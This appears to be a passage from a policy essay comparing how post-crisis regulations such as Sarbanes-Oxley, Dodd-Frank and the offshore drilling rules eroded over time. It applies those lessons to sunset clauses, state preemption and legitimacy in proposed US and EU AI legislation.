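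The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement that auditors assess companies' internal controls proved expensive. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board issued a demanding standard for these audits in 2004 and replaced it with a cheaper one in 2007. Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies in 2010, and in 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. Romano says it took eight years to fix an obvious mistake, whereas Coffee says Congress and regulators cut the requirement back quickly. Coffee's view is more convincing, because the Securities and Exchange Commission kept postponing the requirement for the smallest companies, so they never had to comply with it.

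The effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act are still uncertain. The economist Peter Iliev compared companies just above and below the size at which section 404 first applied, and found that compliance raised audit fees, made reported earnings more cautious and reduced the market value of small companies. In a 2014 review, John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved since 2002, but that there was only weak evidence that the act was the cause.

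Most of the act has nevertheless survived. One reason, according to Patashnik's theory, is that accounting firms earned more from the new audits and large companies had already paid to redesign their controls. In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish the board through a budget bill, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in such a bill.

The Dodd-Frank Act addressed the causes of the 2008 crisis more directly, but it left much of the detail to regulators. By September 2013 they had missed 61% of the 280 rulemaking deadlines that had passed, according to Patashnik and Zelizer. In the first quarter of 2011, 488 companies and other groups reported lobbying on the act. Republicans in Congress also refused to increase the agencies' budgets by much, although the agencies had far more work to do.

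Rules on bankers' pay are Coffee's clearest example. Section 956 required regulators to restrict bonuses that encouraged dangerous risks. In 2011 they proposed delaying part of senior bankers' bonuses but letting each large bank's board decide which other employees the rule would cover. Regulators never adopted that version or a revised one from 2016, so the restrictions never took effect, even though section 956 was not repealed.

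The act also subjected banks with more than $50 billion in assets to stricter supervision. Many people, including Coffee, thought this threshold too low. In May 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply some of the rules to banks above $100 billion. Coffee warned that year that banks in the middle range still needed close supervision. He noted that Countrywide, the reckless mortgage lender at the centre of the 2008 crisis, would have been in that range.

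Three banks of that size failed in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in March after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic in May. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that weaker rules and less assertive supervision after 2018 had contributed. In December 2022, the bank held about 9% less in easily sold assets than the earlier liquidity rules would have required.

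This supports Coffee's warning but does not prove that the old rules would have saved the bank. The bank was in trouble mainly because rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds, but the Federal Reserve's main stress test in 2022 assumed that rates would fall. Supervisors already had 31 unresolved warnings at the bank, so they had failed to use powers they still had.

The bank failures were a second shock, but they produced a weaker response than the first. In July 2023 regulators proposed raising large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. In September 2024, after a long lobbying campaign, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a revised plan that would have raised them by about 9% for the biggest banks.

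Dodd-Frank also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress tried to protect by funding it through the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget. Patashnik and Zelizer thought in 2013 that the bureau might gain power if it built a reputation as a trusted advocate. But the funding arrangement protected it only until its opponents controlled Congress and the presidency. In July 2025, Congress cut the most the bureau could receive from 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5%.

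The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon offshore drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The Obama administration quickly issued some safety rules and split up the Minerals Management Service, so that the officials who collected oil revenue no longer policed safety. Congress passed no major law on drilling safety. The most detailed regulation, on well control and blowout preventers (the valves that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency), took six years to complete.

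The 2016 US offshore well control rule lasted three years before the Trump administration revised it. The revision left about 80% of the provisions unchanged, but some changes were important. Companies could test certain blowout preventers less often, and the outside organisations that checked their equipment no longer needed the regulator's approval. The Biden administration restored some requirements in 2023. Because the rule was an agency regulation, not a statute, each new administration could rewrite it without Congress.

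No American well has had a comparable blowout since 2010, but such accidents were already rare, so this is weak evidence for or against either version of the rule. The separation of safety oversight from revenue collection survived the next two changes of president. Reversing it would have required reorganising whole agencies, while loosening the testing schedule required only a new regulation.

The three regimes fit Coffee's account better than Romano's, because all of them loosened within eight years without a sunset clause. But they eroded only partly, and some of the changes corrected mistakes. The effect of a sunset clause would also have depended heavily on timing. Six years after Sarbanes-Oxley, in July 2008, Democrats controlled Congress and a financial crisis was under way, so Congress would probably have renewed the law. Six years after Dodd-Frank, Republicans controlled both chambers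 and could have demanded large concessions for renewal.

### Sunset and preemption in AI law

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months, and stopped states from regulating how companies develop models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that both the developers' duties and the broadest limits on states would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

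A bipartisan draft on AI proposed that federal law override, or preempt, some state laws for three years. California's, New York's and Illinois's laws on frontier safety would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), though state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. States would keep their power over how people use AI.

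Making the duties and the preemption expire together is better than a sunset clause on the duties alone. Developers would want to keep the preemption and drop the audits, while many safety groups would want the reverse. Neither side could get everything it wanted by blocking a renewal, so both would have a reason to bargain.

AI can change a lot in three years, but that is little time to build an inspection system. A developer that expects the audits to end in 2030 may hire temporary consultants instead of redesigning how it tests models. That would weaken the effect Patashnik observed in airlines, where companies had changed too much to go back. When the law expired, states would also have to restart enforcement they had suspended. A formal review after three years, with the duties continuing unless Congress voted to end them, would provide most of the information Romano wants without these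 drawbacks.

Preemption can also make the whole country's rules depend on one government. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI safety, objected that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a "federal ceiling". If Congress preempted state laws and a later administration neglected the federal law, neither would constrain developers. Something like this happened in banking in 2004, when a federal regulator exempted national banks from most state laws on predatory lending. Congress narrowed that exemption in 2010, after the mortgage crisis.

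Trahan's later plan for the FRONTIER Act would reduce this risk. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one. California's rules would survive if the federal rules weakened. But it isn't always obvious which law is stricter. A state might require reports within 48 hours for a short list of incidents, while federal law might allow 15 days for a much longer list. Developers would argue about such comparisons in court. They would also have to follow several sets of rules, which is the main argument for a single national standard.

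President Trump had already tried to limit state laws without Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state laws, and to consider withholding grants from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports opposition from both parties, including from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who said an executive order "can't block states".

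DeSantis was right about the order's direct legal force, but the threat of losing funding can still discourage a state from passing or enforcing a law. Broadband Breakfast reported in June 2026 that the administration's effort had stalled in the courts. California's SB 53 had taken effect on schedule that January. The next president can also revoke the order in a day.

In the EU, the main threat to the rules' durability has been delay. The AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The proposal did not postpone the safety duties on the most powerful general-purpose models or the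 Commission's power to enforce them.

Coffee thought that European rules would be harder to weaken than American ones because no single party or election controls the EU. The proposal to delay came only 15 months after the AI Act entered into force, which is evidence against his view. Still, the Commission needed the approval of the European Parliament and national governments, whereas an American president can change enforcement priorities alone. Waiting for workable standards could also improve compliance, provided that the delay does not lead companies to expect more delays.

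### Legitimacy

People may cooperate with a rule they dislike if they think officials made and applied it fairly. The psychologist Tom Tyler developed this idea in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed about half of them again a year later. Those who considered the police and courts legitimate reported obeying the law more. Respondents' views of legitimacy depended less on whether they had won or lost than on whether officials had listened to them, been neutral and treated them with respect.

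Critics point out that Tyler relied on what people said about their own behaviour, and that law-abiding people may think better of the police anyway. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research in 2017 and found little evidence that fairer treatment by officials causes people to obey the law more. Experiments have produced mixed results even on attitudes. When Australian police followed a polite script during random breath tests, drivers thought better of them, but a similar trial in Scotland slightly reduced drivers' trust.

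Companies are different again, because lawyers and managers decide whether to comply and may be weighing costs. The nearest evidence comes from Australian nursing homes, where John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found that compliance improved more when managers felt inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Nursing homes are much smaller than frontier developers, though, and their managers deal with inspectors in person.

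Fair procedure also matters for a legal reason, because courts can strike down a rule that officials adopted badly. Dodd-Frank expressly allowed the SEC to help shareholders nominate directors, but a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's rule in 2011 because the agency had not properly analysed the costs and benefits. An AI regulator that skipped such steps to act quickly after a shock could lose its rule a year later. The 18-day restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026 ended before any court ruled on it, but a permanent rule with so little public explanation would have been easy to challenge in court.

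A fair procedure also gives developers less excuse to withhold cooperation. Regulators need engineers to explain how a model works and to mention problems that official forms don't cover. A company that believes officials are punishing it for political reasons will probably send lawyers instead. A regulator anxious to seem reasonable may weaken its actual requirements, which would bring it close to capture. But it can listen to a developer's objections and publish an answer without accepting them.

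Partisanship also affects how long rules last. Sarbanes-Oxley passed the House by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0. Only three Republicans in each chamber voted for Dodd-Frank, and their party attacked it from the start. But 17 members of the Senate's Democratic caucus supported the 2018 law that loosened it, so party loyalty does not fully explain why it was weakened. The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, passed without any Republican votes. By 2017, millions of people stood to lose insurance if it was repealed, and a repeal attempt failed by one vote in the Senate.

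A law on frontier AI would have no such group of beneficiaries, so it would need support from both parties more than a health law does. Democrats will need some Republican votes in the new Senate anyway. They may have to give up some provisions to win those votes, but a law that both parties helped write would be harder for the next Congress to abandon.
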